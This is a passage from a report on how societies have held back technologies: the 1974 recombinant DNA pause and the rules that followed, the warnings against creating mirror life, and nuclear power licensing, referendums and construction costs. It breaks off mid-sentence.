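Money was probably the strongest reason to follow the guidelines. An applicant for an NIH grant had to estimate the hazards and certify that the right facilities, procedures and training were available. The university also needed a biohazard committee, and the scientists who reviewed the application checked the applicant's judgement. Singer lists four other federal bodies that had applied the guidelines to their own grantees by January 1977, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense. The guidelines were not law, but an agency could enforce them on anyone it funded, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) pointed out.

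The guidelines recommended that every paper on recombinant DNA describe the containment used, so scientists who broke the containment rules would have had to lie in print or forgo credit for the work by not publishing it.

No grant conditions backed the 1974 pause, which relied more on the field's small size. Every recombinant DNA experiment that the Berg letter cites, published or unpublished, involved at least one of its signatories. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered splicing genes into plasmids, both signed. The unilateralist's curse was less of a risk because there were few actors and the most capable had already agreed to wait. Researchers also gave up little by waiting, since most of the deferred work was delayed only seven months, many related experiments were still allowed, and nobody lost a discovery to a competitor as long as the competitors waited too.

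None of this gave the NIH much power over private companies. Singer expected them to comply voluntarily, and officials were looking for ways to extend the rules to privately funded research. But the agency had no grant to withdraw if a company failed to comply. Commercial interest was also growing quickly. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, two years after signing the letter, and in 1978 the company announced that it had helped produce human insulin in bacteria.

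### Cambridge, Congress and the relaxation of the rules

In July 1976, two weeks after the NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to halt all work at the P3 and P4 levels for three months. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, some of its own scientists had objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had held public hearings. The council also appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, a group of residents who did not work on recombinant DNA, to study the question. It later extended the pause.

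The board spent months questioning experts on both sides. In January 1977 it recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and in February the council wrote this into a city ordinance. Unlike the NIH guidelines, the ordinance applied to everyone in the city, including private companies. The Cambridge pause lasted about as long as the scientists' self-imposed one.

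Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978. The main ones, from Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Paul Rogers, would have extended federal rules to private laboratories nationwide. Supporters of regulation disagreed about who should run it and whether cities could set stricter rules than the federal government. Many scientists lobbied against the bills, and none became law. An agency and a city council made the rules instead, as Tsebelis would predict.

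Meanwhile, the feared dangers came to look less likely. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that gene splicing was very unlikely to turn *E. coli* K12 into a bacterium that could cause epidemics. NIH scientists then tested one of the original worries by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*. Mice that received the live bacteria did not become infected with the virus. The NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

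The organisers had planned for this. They chose strict precautions because nobody knew the risks, and the NIH guidelines called for a review at least once a year. People may have accepted strict rules more readily in 1976 because they had reason to expect looser ones later.

### How much the episode proves

On the most admiring reading, the scientists saw a possible danger before anyone had been hurt and put off work they wanted to do. In a 2015 case study, *The Asilomar Conference*, the researcher Katja Grace found that the scientists were worried about immediate dangers rather than distant ones, and that the dangers they feared turned out to be practically nonexistent. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time.

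Although the alarm proved false, the scientists didn't know in 1974 that the experiments were safe. The pause is therefore still good evidence that people in a competitive field can stop when they are worried, though it is poor evidence that they will stop when the danger is real. It also helped that an accident would have harmed the scientists and their technicians first, which isn't true of every technology.

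Critics see the episode mainly as a way for scientists to keep control. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the organisers treated the problem as keeping microbes inside laboratories, which left out biological weapons and the ethics of genetic engineering. Sheldon Krimsky, who served on the Cambridge board, made similar criticisms in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued that Asilomar is a bad model for governing gene editing because experts there decided which questions mattered.

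The documents support much of this. Neither the Berg letter nor the Asilomar statement discusses weapons or the genetic alteration of people. Singer lists 14 members of the NIH advisory committee, and only one, a professor of public affairs, clearly came from outside science and medicine. The NIH was also writing rules for research it funded. Grace thinks it plausible that the conference helped scientists avoid regulation.

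The restraint was real even if its motive was selfish. If scientists held back partly because they feared what Congress or a city council might do, divided power helped to produce the pause. The narrow agenda probably also explains how so many people agreed within a few days. A meeting that also had to settle the ethics of genetic engineering might not have reached any agreement. The criticism is stronger on the question of who decides that a pause should end. The scientists ended theirs once they were satisfied, and the people of Cambridge then wanted to make their own judgment.

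The pause was short, and its organisers never intended to give the technology up. Bacteria were making human insulin four years after it began. The episode is therefore almost no use as evidence about permanent bans. It does count against the claim that powerful technologies cannot be slowed, because the delay was deliberate and lasted until it had served its purpose. Some of the restraint also outlasted the pause. The 1976 guidelines deferred any deliberate release of organisms with recombinant DNA into the environment, and the first authorised outdoor test in the United States took place only in 1987, after a lawsuit had blocked an earlier attempt.

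The episode is least informative about foreign rivalry. Scientists abroad joined the pause, and Britain wrote its own guidelines, which Singer thought were similar to the American ones. The Soviet Union was starting a secret programme to engineer germs for weapons at about the same time, but Western governments learned its scale only years later, so nobody in 1974 had to decide whether to pause while a known rival continued.

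### The appeal not to create mirror life

Scientists have since made similar appeals, including on heritable gene editing and, in 2023, on AI. The closest successor to the Berg letter is a warning about mirror life, published in *Science* in December 2024 by 38 scientists working in nine countries, including China and the United States.

Many biological molecules have a handedness, like gloves. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that the amino acids in natural proteins are almost all left-handed, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. Mirror bacteria would have every such molecule reversed. Immune systems evolved to recognise the natural forms, as did the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check, so they might not respond to mirror bacteria. Most antibiotics would probably not work either. In the worst case, the bacteria could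 cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants and spread through the environment like an invasive species.

The 2024 group went further than Berg's. The scientists at Asilomar settled on containment, but the 2024 group said that nobody should create mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures", unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Their appeal has no planned end, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build a mirror organism.

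Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota and one of the 38, had been trying to make a mirror cell but stopped because of the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) says several other scientists have also dropped the goal. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no group is known to be building mirror organisms, although the European Union, the United States and China funded such projects, some as recently as 2019.

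So far, however, scientists have given up little by agreeing. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., November 2026) confirmed that mirror life still did not exist and might be possible in ten to 30 years. The benefits also look small. Mirror bacteria could make mirror-image drugs, which may last longer in the body, but the WHO thinks chemists could make enough of these drugs without the bacteria. For now, mirror life therefore does poorly on the tests of demand and feasibility. The appeal for restraint is more useful for showing whether scientists can organise it before anyone has a product to defend.

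By late 2026, warnings about mirror life had won a good deal of official agreement but had apparently led to few binding rules. A German government advisory committee on biological safety reviewed the analysis behind them in 2025 and supported its main findings. According to a United Nations University summary, a brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for responsible policy well before mirror life becomes feasible. An international group convened by the Carnegie Endowment is preparing recommendations for governments. Its four co-chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Carnegie's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*.

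The hardest question is which research toward a mirror cell to stop. Ireland describes two useful lines of work, making mirror-image molecules and building an ordinary cell from scratch, that could together lead to a mirror cell. The WHO says some scientists would stop short of making a mirror-image version of the ribosome, which assembles a cell's proteins. At a 2026 panel in Geneva, Gérard Escher, an adviser to a Swiss foundation that studies emerging science, argued for a few clear red lines instead of broad rules that try to anticipate every danger (GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*).

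A single violator would also matter far more with mirror life than in 1974. A contributor to *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that society can limit the harm from people who break the rules on other dangerous technologies, but might not be able to with mirror life. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, worry that someone may reject the warnings or believe that mirror bacteria would make a controllable weapon. They recommend that the United States work with China and start on laws and treaties now, because these take a long time. They also say it should commit to not developing mirror life even if it suspects that others are doing so, which is the right choice in Grace's game when building means certain destruction.

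## How licensing, courts and votes stopped nuclear plants

The scientists who paused gene splicing in 1974 gave up a few months of work. Nuclear power is a harder test of whether democracies can slow a technology, because American utilities had already ordered dozens of reactors when opposition became strong, and the federal government supported them. No American law has ever banned new plants nationwide, yet utilities ordered none for decades after 1978. Austria, Italy and Germany gave up nuclear power through open political decisions. France, which is also a democracy, gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power.

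### Local protests and the order boom

A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting and regulating the industry. Companies hesitated because an accident could cost far more than private insurers would cover. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government insurance. Senator Clinton Anderson used the bill to require a public hearing on every reactor application, which the AEC opposed. According to the official history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over as regulator, the AEC accepted the hearings because it wanted the insurance. Opponents of nuclear power used those hearings for decades.

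One of the first serious fights was over Bodega Bay, on the California coast, where a utility wanted to build a reactor near the San Andreas fault. Residents protested in 1963 and 1964, the AEC's own staff came to doubt the site, and the company dropped the plan. The residents had good reason to object. The Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) reports that until then, nobody had considered earthquakes in designing a nuclear plant. Protests also helped stop a reactor in the middle of New York City.

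These were local victories, and the industry was about to boom. Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Nuclear power therefore passes the test of demand, although General Electric and Westinghouse created some of that demand by selling early plants at fixed prices, losing hundreds of millions of dollars on them.

The boom overwhelmed the regulators. Between 1965 and 1970 their caseload grew by about 600 per cent and their staff by about 50 per cent, so the average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. The new reactors were also much bigger than any in operation. Engineers expected a small reactor's containment building to hold even a melted core, but a large reactor's might not, so safety depended on the emergency cooling system.

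In 1970 and 1971, researchers tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long. About 90 per cent of the emergency cooling water escaped through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) thought it could soon settle the question. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. When the results came out, critics called for a moratorium on licences. The AEC held 135 days of hearings, at which its own experts disagreed with each other.

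### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The Atomic Energy Commission feared that this would slow licensing, so it wrote rules that kept the extra work small. Environmentalists sued over these rules and over a plant under construction at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. They won in the D.C. Circuit in 1971 (*Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission*).

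The judges wrote that the AEC's reading of the law "makes a mockery of the Act" and rejected four of its rules. They held that licensing boards had to consider environmental harm even if nobody raised it at the hearing, and that the AEC could not exclude the subject from hearings announced before March 1971. The AEC also could not treat another agency's certificate, such as one on water quality, as settling the matter. It had to weigh a plant's harms and benefits itself, because a plant might meet every standard and still do more harm than good.

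The last holding concerned plants that already had construction permits. The AEC had planned to wait until they were complete before considering any changes. The judges said changes would by then be so expensive that the AEC would probably accept the environmental damage. The AEC therefore had to consider altering plants during construction, and even halting work temporarily. It had argued that the country faced a power crisis, but the judges said this could not justify ignoring the environment in every case.

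The ruling added a step to every application and gave opponents a requirement they could enforce in court, but it did not forbid any reactors. Resources for the Future, a research institute, counted 97 affected reactors at the time and noted that the AEC let most construction continue, including at Calvert Cliffs, where both reactors later opened. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*, the ruling considerably delayed all the plants then on order or under construction.

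The AEC could have appealed, but its new chairman, James Schlesinger, decided against it. He told the industry not to expect the agency "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". This fits Tsebelis's argument about active judges. Congress had passed a vague law, a court interpreted it strictly, and the agency accepted the ruling.

### Rules that changed during construction

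In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. President Richard Nixon had asked for a new agency after the Arab oil embargo, partly because he hoped it would license plants faster. But the new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had no duty to promote nuclear power, so its safety staff no longer worked for people whose main goal was to get reactors built.

The two agencies published regulatory guides describing acceptable ways to design and build a plant. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff, quoted by the Institute for Progress, counted 21 guides in 1971 and 143 in 1978. There were good reasons for many of them. In 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at Browns Ferry in Alabama started a cable fire that disabled much of the plant's safety equipment. The NRC then tightened its fire rules.

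Regulators often applied new rules to plants already under construction. Builders had to stop, wait for new drawings and sometimes tear out finished work. In a 1980 study, workers at nuclear sites lost almost six hours a week redoing work and another 11 waiting for materials and tools.

Delay was expensive because utilities borrowed heavily to build. Suppose a utility has spent $2 billion, borrowed at 10 per cent interest, on a half-built plant when the regulator orders it to move some cables. The work costs $60 million and holds up the plant for a year. The utility pays $200 million in interest over that year, so the change costs $260 million. If the delay lasts two years, the interest comes to $420 million. Had the order come when the utility had spent only $100 million on drawings, there would have been no cables to move, and a year's interest would have been $10 million.

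In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, the policy analyst Roger Pielke estimates that, at a rate of 7 per cent, each year of delay today would add about $700 million to the cost of a $10 billion project.

Komanoff (1985), in *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, warned against overstating the role of interest in the cost of nuclear plants, and blamed most of the real increase on growing complexity and closer regulation. At 10 per cent interest, customers are no worse off paying $3.3 billion for a plant next year than $3 billion today, because they keep their money for the extra year. But the utility still has to raise cash while it waits, and it may run out of lenders.

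Opponents could therefore do serious harm to nuclear projects without winning the argument about safety. In a doctoral thesis on licensing cases since 1966, Cohen (1979) found that interveners in hearings greatly affected the process and the cost of plants but did not force any major design changes. The share of the overall cost increase due to regulation is disputed, though *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) puts it at 30 per cent or more for 1976 to 1988.

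### Three Mile Island and the end of new orders

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Little radiation escaped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for nearly a year and then required many changes, including at plants still being built. Pielke reports that plants under construction at the time of the accident typically took more than twice as long to complete as earlier ones.

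The accident made things worse for the industry, but utilities had already stopped ordering reactors. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, records that utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors between 1972 and 1983. They had cancelled or indefinitely postponed every reactor ordered since 1975, and had ordered none since 1978.

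Some of the reasons for the American slowdown had nothing to do with safety. Demand for electricity grew by 7.1 per cent a year from 1960 to 1972 but by only 2.6 per cent a year from 1973 to 1982, so utilities needed fewer plants of any kind, and they were also short of money. But they cancelled more than twice as many nuclear units as coal units, and were still planning new coal plants. The real cost of a nuclear plant had risen more than fivefold, compared with about threefold for a coal plant. The slowdown therefore only partly passes the test of motive, because costs that came from safety requirements count as restraint but slower growth in demand does not.

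The anti-nuclear movement did poorly when it asked voters for a ban. In June 1976, about two-thirds of California voters rejected strict limits on nuclear plants. But just before the vote, the state legislature had passed a milder law forbidding new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of the waste permanently. Only the federal government may regulate radiation safety, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because it accepted that California's motive was economic.

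A local government with no power to deny a licence could also, in effect, veto a plant by refusing to help plan for an evacuation. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required an evacuation plan for the area around each plant. In 1983 Suffolk County, home of the Shoreham plant, decided that nobody could evacuate Long Island safely, and it refused to take part in planning. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, backed the county. The utility finished the reactor and ran it briefly at low power, but in 1989 it agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar.

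AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) calls the American situation almost a de facto moratorium and notes that opponents never defeated nuclear power in national politics. The restraint applied only to new plants. Utilities kept finishing reactors they had started, and the United States still has the largest reactor fleet in the world.

In the 2000s the government tried to restart construction. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a think tank, reports that Congress raised the NRC's budget by two-thirds to handle an expected wave of applications that never came. Cheap natural gas and the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan ended the revival, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Why Some Nations Choose Nuclear Power*. Since 2000, American companies have cancelled more than 30 planned reactors and completed three, by the count in the MIT Climate Portal's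 *Are nuclear power plants too expensive to build?* (2026). By then, the price of the last few plants was enough to deter utilities even without organised opposition.

### Countries that decided by vote

Austria had finished its first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky called a referendum on whether to switch it on. On 5 November 1978, 50.5 per cent of voters said no, a margin of under 30,000 votes. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month and wrote the ban into the constitution in 1999.

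This is one of the clearest cases of restraint. The government wanted the plant and had paid for it, the plant was ready to run, and the ban has lasted for 48 years. The voters' motive is slightly less clear. Chancellor Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people may have voted no to remove him. But he stayed, won the next election, and did not bring the plant back.

Italy held a referendum on nuclear power in November 1987, a year and a half after the reactor explosion at Chernobyl. Voters answered three technical questions, on matters such as payments to towns that accepted power plants, none of them about closing the existing reactors. But 70 to 80 per cent took the anti-nuclear side on each question, and Italy had shut all four of its plants by 1990. A government elected in 2008 called this a terrible mistake that had cost more than €50 billion and began to plan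 new reactors. In June 2011, three months after Fukushima, 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan.

Both Italian votes came soon after a disaster, when voters may have been most frightened. But the first decision lasted through the calmer years between them, partly because it made going without nuclear power the default. After 1990, a government that wanted nuclear power had to start from nothing and risk another referendum.

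In February 1975, local people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-west Germany, where winegrowers feared that vapour from the cooling towers would harm their vines. Police removed them, but thousands came back and stayed for months. A court blocked the plant in 1977. A higher court allowed it in 1982, but by then the state government had lost interest, and the plant was never built.

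The movement that began at Wyhl helped to create the Green Party, and no new reactor construction started in Germany after 1982. In 1998 the Greens entered the national government with the Social Democrats, and the coalition passed a law to phase out nuclear power gradually. Angela Merkel's government gave the plants more time in 2010. After Fukushima, Merkel reversed course within days and set the end of 2022 as the deadline. The government postponed it by a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the last three reactors closed on 15 April 2023. Closing reactors had meant burning more coal, which by one estimate caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

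Germany's last nuclear plants closed 48 years after protesters occupied the reactor site at Wyhl. To get a phase-out, the protesters needed a political party, the Greens, and the Greens needed a coalition partner. Even then, the phase-out might not have survived without the Fukushima accident.

Voters have sometimes chosen to keep plants open. In 2016 the Swiss rejected early closure of theirs by 54 per cent to 46. The Kleinman Center notes that opposition to closure was strongest near the plants, which provide jobs and taxes. People who oppose a proposed reactor may be just as strongly opposed to closing one they already have.

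### Why similar movements had different effects

France had large anti-nuclear protests too. In March 1974, after the oil crisis, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a huge programme of reactors without public or parliamentary debate. The state-owned utility EDF built 58 reactors in three standard series. Pielke reports that each reactor in the first series typically took 65 to 90 months to build, whereas American reactors of the late 1970s routinely took 150 to 200.

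The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt tried to explain such differences in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), which compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. Kitschelt asked how easily opponents could get their demands into the political system. This was easier where there were more parties, an independent legislature and officials who listened to outside groups. Kitschelt then asked how well the government could carry out a policy once it had chosen one. A central government that controlled the industry, and faced weak courts, could do so more easily. The results look roughly like this:

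| | Access for opponents | Government's power to carry out policy | What the movement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | A referendum and a planned phase-out |
| United States | Open | Weak | Stricter procedures and long delays, but no national decision |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Delays in court and a new party |
| France | Closed | Strong | Very little |

The American anti-nuclear movement worked mostly through hearings, courts and state governments, because these were open to it. Delay also made it harder for private utilities to raise money from investors. In West Germany the main parties all supported nuclear power, so opponents turned to site occupations and lawsuits. The federal government could not simply push its programme through, because state governments issued the licences and judges could suspend them. Neither lawsuits nor delay worked well in France.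 The courts rarely stopped a plant, and the utility EDF had state backing, so it did not need to worry about scaring off investors.

Sweden shows that a state able to phase out nuclear power can also reverse that decision. Political parties listened to opponents of nuclear power, and after a referendum in 1980 parliament decided to close all the country's reactors by 2010. The government had the power to do it, but later parliaments dropped the deadline and in 2010 allowed new reactors to replace old ones. Sweden still runs six of its 12 reactors.

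Kitschelt's four countries are too few to separate the effects of politics from other differences, such as the United States having plenty of coal and France having little fuel of its own. His explanation also relies on lasting features of a country, so it can't easily account for sudden decisions like Merkel's. James Jasper, in *Nuclear Politics* (1990), put more weight on which officials won the arguments inside each government.

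Still, it fits the idea that a project is easier to stop when more bodies must approve it. In the United States, many bodies had to approve a power station, whereas in France the central government controlled most of the approvals. Pielke notes that the countries that kept costs down, including South Korea and China, also concentrated authority. For nuclear power, then, the comparative claim seems to be backwards. More divided governments were better at stopping reactors than governments with concentrated power, which were better at building them.

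The record provides less evidence about how foreign rivalry affects such decisions. The United States went without new reactor orders while France, the Soviet Union and later China kept building, but French reactors posed little threat to American ones.

### The return of nuclear power

Several governments have recently loosened their restraints. Belgium's parliament voted in May 2025 to repeal a 2003 law that had banned new reactors and required old ones to close. Two reactors still closed later that year because their operator had long prepared to shut them down, and two others will run until 2035. In Italy, the cabinet approved a bill in October 2025 to prepare the way for new nuclear plants, despite the two referendums.

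Taiwan closed its last reactor on 17 May 2025, a few days after its legislature changed the law to allow longer licences. In August, about 4.3 million people voted to restart the plant and 1.5 million voted against. The proposal still failed because the rules favour the status quo, requiring support from a quarter of all eligible voters, or about five million people.

Japan shut down all 50 of its usable reactors after the Fukushima accident and began restarting them in 2015. In January 2026 TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima plant, restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its first restart since the accident. It first needed the consent of the governor of Niigata prefecture. No law gives governors this veto, but companies have been unwilling to restart reactors without their agreement.

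The restraint was less permanent where the plants survived. A Japanese reactor could restart within hours of getting permission, but German owners have been dismantling theirs, so a new law would not bring those plants back.

The US Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to speed up reactor licensing. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation standards. He also set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050.

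Much of the new interest in nuclear power comes from technology companies that need electricity for AI data centres. The Carnegie Endowment describes a 2024 deal in which Microsoft agreed to buy more than 800 megawatts from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island, an undamaged unit next to the one that melted. Amazon is working with a reactor developer on more than five gigawatts of small reactors by 2039. These buyers have more money than most utilities and may accept higher prices.

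The old obstacles remain, however. The most recent American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were seven years late and $17 billion over budget. In 2023 the company NuScale gave up a plan for six small reactors in Idaho because costs had risen and too few customers had signed up. In April 2025 Carnegie expected large-scale use of new designs to be at least a decade away. Repealing a restriction is much easier than rebuilding an industry that has lost its suppliers and skilled workers.

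Some critics think governments are now removing restraints that people still need. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) object to weakening two principles of radiation safety. One is the assumption that any dose, however small, adds some risk of cancer. The other is that plants should keep doses as low as they reasonably can, even below the legal limit. They say nobody has a well-tested replacement for either. They also point out that nuclear projects often take 10 to 20 years, so relaxing the rules will not meet AI companies' demand for power by 2028.

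They are also worried about regulators losing their independence. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners. Supporters of reform share some of this concern. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues' July 2026 history of attempts to reform the NRC, *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, found that the current changes were making the agency more efficient. But it warned that going further could damage public confidence and the NRC's independence, which the industry had needed to grow. The AEC's experience supports this warning, because hiding the cooling tests to protect the boom in reactor orders helped destroy public trust in the agency.

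## What statistics on nuclear power say about regulation, democracy and cost

Economists and political scientists have studied the costs of individual plants and records of which countries built reactors and when. They tried to find out how much regulation slowed nuclear power and whether divided governments are generally better at stopping it, since the histories of a few countries can't settle either question. They have also tried to estimate what people gave up by doing without nuclear power.

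### Did regulation cause the American slowdown?

Technologies usually get cheaper as people build more of them. The learning rate is the percentage by which the cost falls each time the total capacity built so far doubles. If the cost is proportional to *x*⁻ᵇ, where *x* is that total capacity, the learning rate is 1 − 2⁻ᵇ.

One guideline for estimating the cost of new reactor designs assumes a learning rate of 6 per cent, meaning that costs fall by 6 per cent each time capacity doubles. Eash-Gates and colleagues compared such assumptions with the record of 107 American plants, using overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction. The plants' learning rate was minus 115 per cent, so each doubling of capacity multiplied the cost by 2.15. After three doublings, a plant that first cost $1 billion would cost about $830 million under the guideline, but nearly $10 billion at the industry's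 actual rate.

Part of the rise could have come from utilities switching to more complicated designs, so Eash-Gates and colleagues also examined each of the four standard designs that American utilities built in large numbers. The first plant was the cheapest in three of the designs and among the cheapest in the fourth. Costs therefore rose even when utilities kept ordering roughly the same reactor.

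This is evidence against the idea that repetition alone makes reactors cheap, but it doesn't show what went wrong. Builders worked under stricter rules on the later plants of a design, so their task may have become harder faster than their skills improved. Plants with the same reactor also differed in other ways. A 2015 study by Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, which Eash-Gates and colleagues cite, found that standardisation did reduce costs in both France and the United States.

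To find out why costs rose, Eash-Gates and colleagues split the cost of one common type of plant into 61 accounts. Indirect costs, which cover engineers, planners, site supervisors, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, made up 72 per cent of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The rest was direct costs, which cover the physical parts of the plant and the people who install them.

The 72 per cent cannot be attributed to regulation alone, because bad management creates work for engineers and supervisors just as new rules do. In its cost database, last updated in 1988, the Department of Energy blamed the many new rules and the way owners reacted to them. It also blamed too little design time before construction, parts that clashed on site, managers preoccupied with inspections, and the low morale that resulted from all this.

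These causes also make each other worse. Suppose a new fire rule forces engineers to reroute some cables. A well-run site moves its electricians to another building while it waits for the drawings, and the rule costs it $10 million. A badly run site wastes $10 million even without the rule. With the rule, its electricians stand idle for months, and the total loss is $50 million. Either removing the rule or managing the site well would have cut the loss to $10 million, so the rule and the managers are each responsible for 80 per cent of it. Because these shares add up to more than 100 per cent, the $50 million can't be divided into one part caused by the rule and another caused by the managers.

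It is also hard to tell from surveys of workers how much delay regulation caused. Workers at nuclear sites in this period were unproductive for about 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, and missing materials and tools accounted for 27 per cent of the wasted time. Eash-Gates and colleagues treat these shortages as mostly unrelated to safety rules. But after Three Mile Island, regulators demanded more documentation of the materials used in plants, so a valve might have arrived late because its supplier was still completing the documents.

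Eash-Gates and colleagues then studied the containment building in more detail. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount a worker installed in an hour fell by about 40 per cent for steel and 50 per cent for concrete. At a constant wage, the labour cost of installing a cubic metre therefore rose by two-thirds for steel and doubled for concrete. Productivity in the construction industry as a whole fell by only about 14 per cent. At nuclear sites, productivity dropped most sharply between 1979 and 1980, just after the accident at Three Mile Island, which suggests that regulation mattered.

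Their estimate that safety rules caused about 30 per cent of the cost increase covers only the direct cost of the containment building from 1976 to 2017. That cost was 3 to 4 per cent of the cost of a plant, and about 80 per cent of its increase came after 1987, when American utilities had ordered no reactors for almost a decade. The estimate therefore does little to explain why they stopped ordering.

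The estimate may also understate how much safety mattered, because it counts only direct interference with work on site, such as inspections. The biggest cause of the increase after 1987 was a new Westinghouse design with a steel shell five times as thick. The thicker shell was part of a system that cools the reactor in an emergency without relying on operators, but Eash-Gates and colleagues count the change as research and development. They assigned the fall in productivity before 1987 to several causes at once, based on their reading of the engineering literature. This is reasonable, but the resulting shares depend on their judgement.

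Comparing countries is another way to test the role of regulation. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus of the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute published overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose much less outside the United States, and fell in South Korea. Something about the United States must therefore have made its costs rise so fast. Regulation is an obvious candidate, but South Korea also had a single state-backed utility that built similar plants one after another.

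Critics, including the energy researchers Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler, objected that the data included early demonstration reactors and left out interest. Verified cost data from China, Japan and South Korea are also largely missing, according to Eash-Gates and colleagues.

Overnight costs leave out interest, which hides the cost of delay. By one estimate, interest made up about 35 per cent of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65 per cent for those begun a decade later. If a plant from each period had the same overnight cost of $650 million, the older one would have cost $1 billion in total and the newer one about $1.86 billion. Some of the extra interest reflected the inflation of the 1970s, so not all of it was due to delay.

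Other writers blame regulation for most of the increase. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts case study of nuclear power, reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger attributes this to increasingly strict rules, especially ones that changed during construction. The engineer Jack Devanney, whom Heninger cites, thinks nuclear electricity could cost only $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour under better regulation, compared with well over $100 for new American plants. (A megawatt-hour is roughly what an American home uses in a month.)

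The timing fits this account but would also fit an industry building larger plants than it knew how to manage. The ninefold increase may also start from too low a base, because manufacturers sold some 1960s plants at a loss.

Regulation made American reactors more expensive, but nobody has measured by how much. The exact amount matters less for the argument about restraint, because even a small increase can change a utility's decision. In a hypothetical case, coal power costs $50 per megawatt-hour and the cost of nuclear power rises from $30 to $60. If safety rules caused 40 per cent of that rise, nuclear power would have cost $48 without them, and the utility would have chosen it. If coal power cost $40 instead, the utility would have chosen coal with or without the rules. Utilities also had to estimate these costs in advance, and plants begun after 1970 exceeded their estimates by an average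 of 241 per cent.

A long halt in construction may also raise costs. At the two American projects begun in the 2010s, builders placed concrete eight to 13 times more slowly than the industry's guidelines assumed. Eash-Gates and colleagues suggest that extra quality checks and gaps in skills and training were among the reasons.

### Are democracies less likely to build reactors?

If dividing political power makes reactors easier to stop, we would expect democracies to build fewer of them. *Democratic quality and nuclear power* (Neumann, Sorge and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 166 countries from 1960 to 2017. It found that less democratic countries were more likely to introduce nuclear power, and that countries with at least one nuclear warhead were more likely to keep using it.

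Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Failing the formative phase*, reached a different conclusion. They followed 79 countries from 1950 to 2018, leaving out those whose electricity grids were too small for a reactor and those that had never expressed interest in one. They recorded the year each country connected its first sizeable reactor to the grid. Pakistan, for example, opened a 90-megawatt reactor in 1972, but it was small for its time and Pakistan didn't open another until 2000, so they used 2000.

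Their results are easiest to read as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20 per cent chance means odds of 0.25. An odds ratio of 2 means that some factor doubles the odds. The method, logistic regression, assumes that

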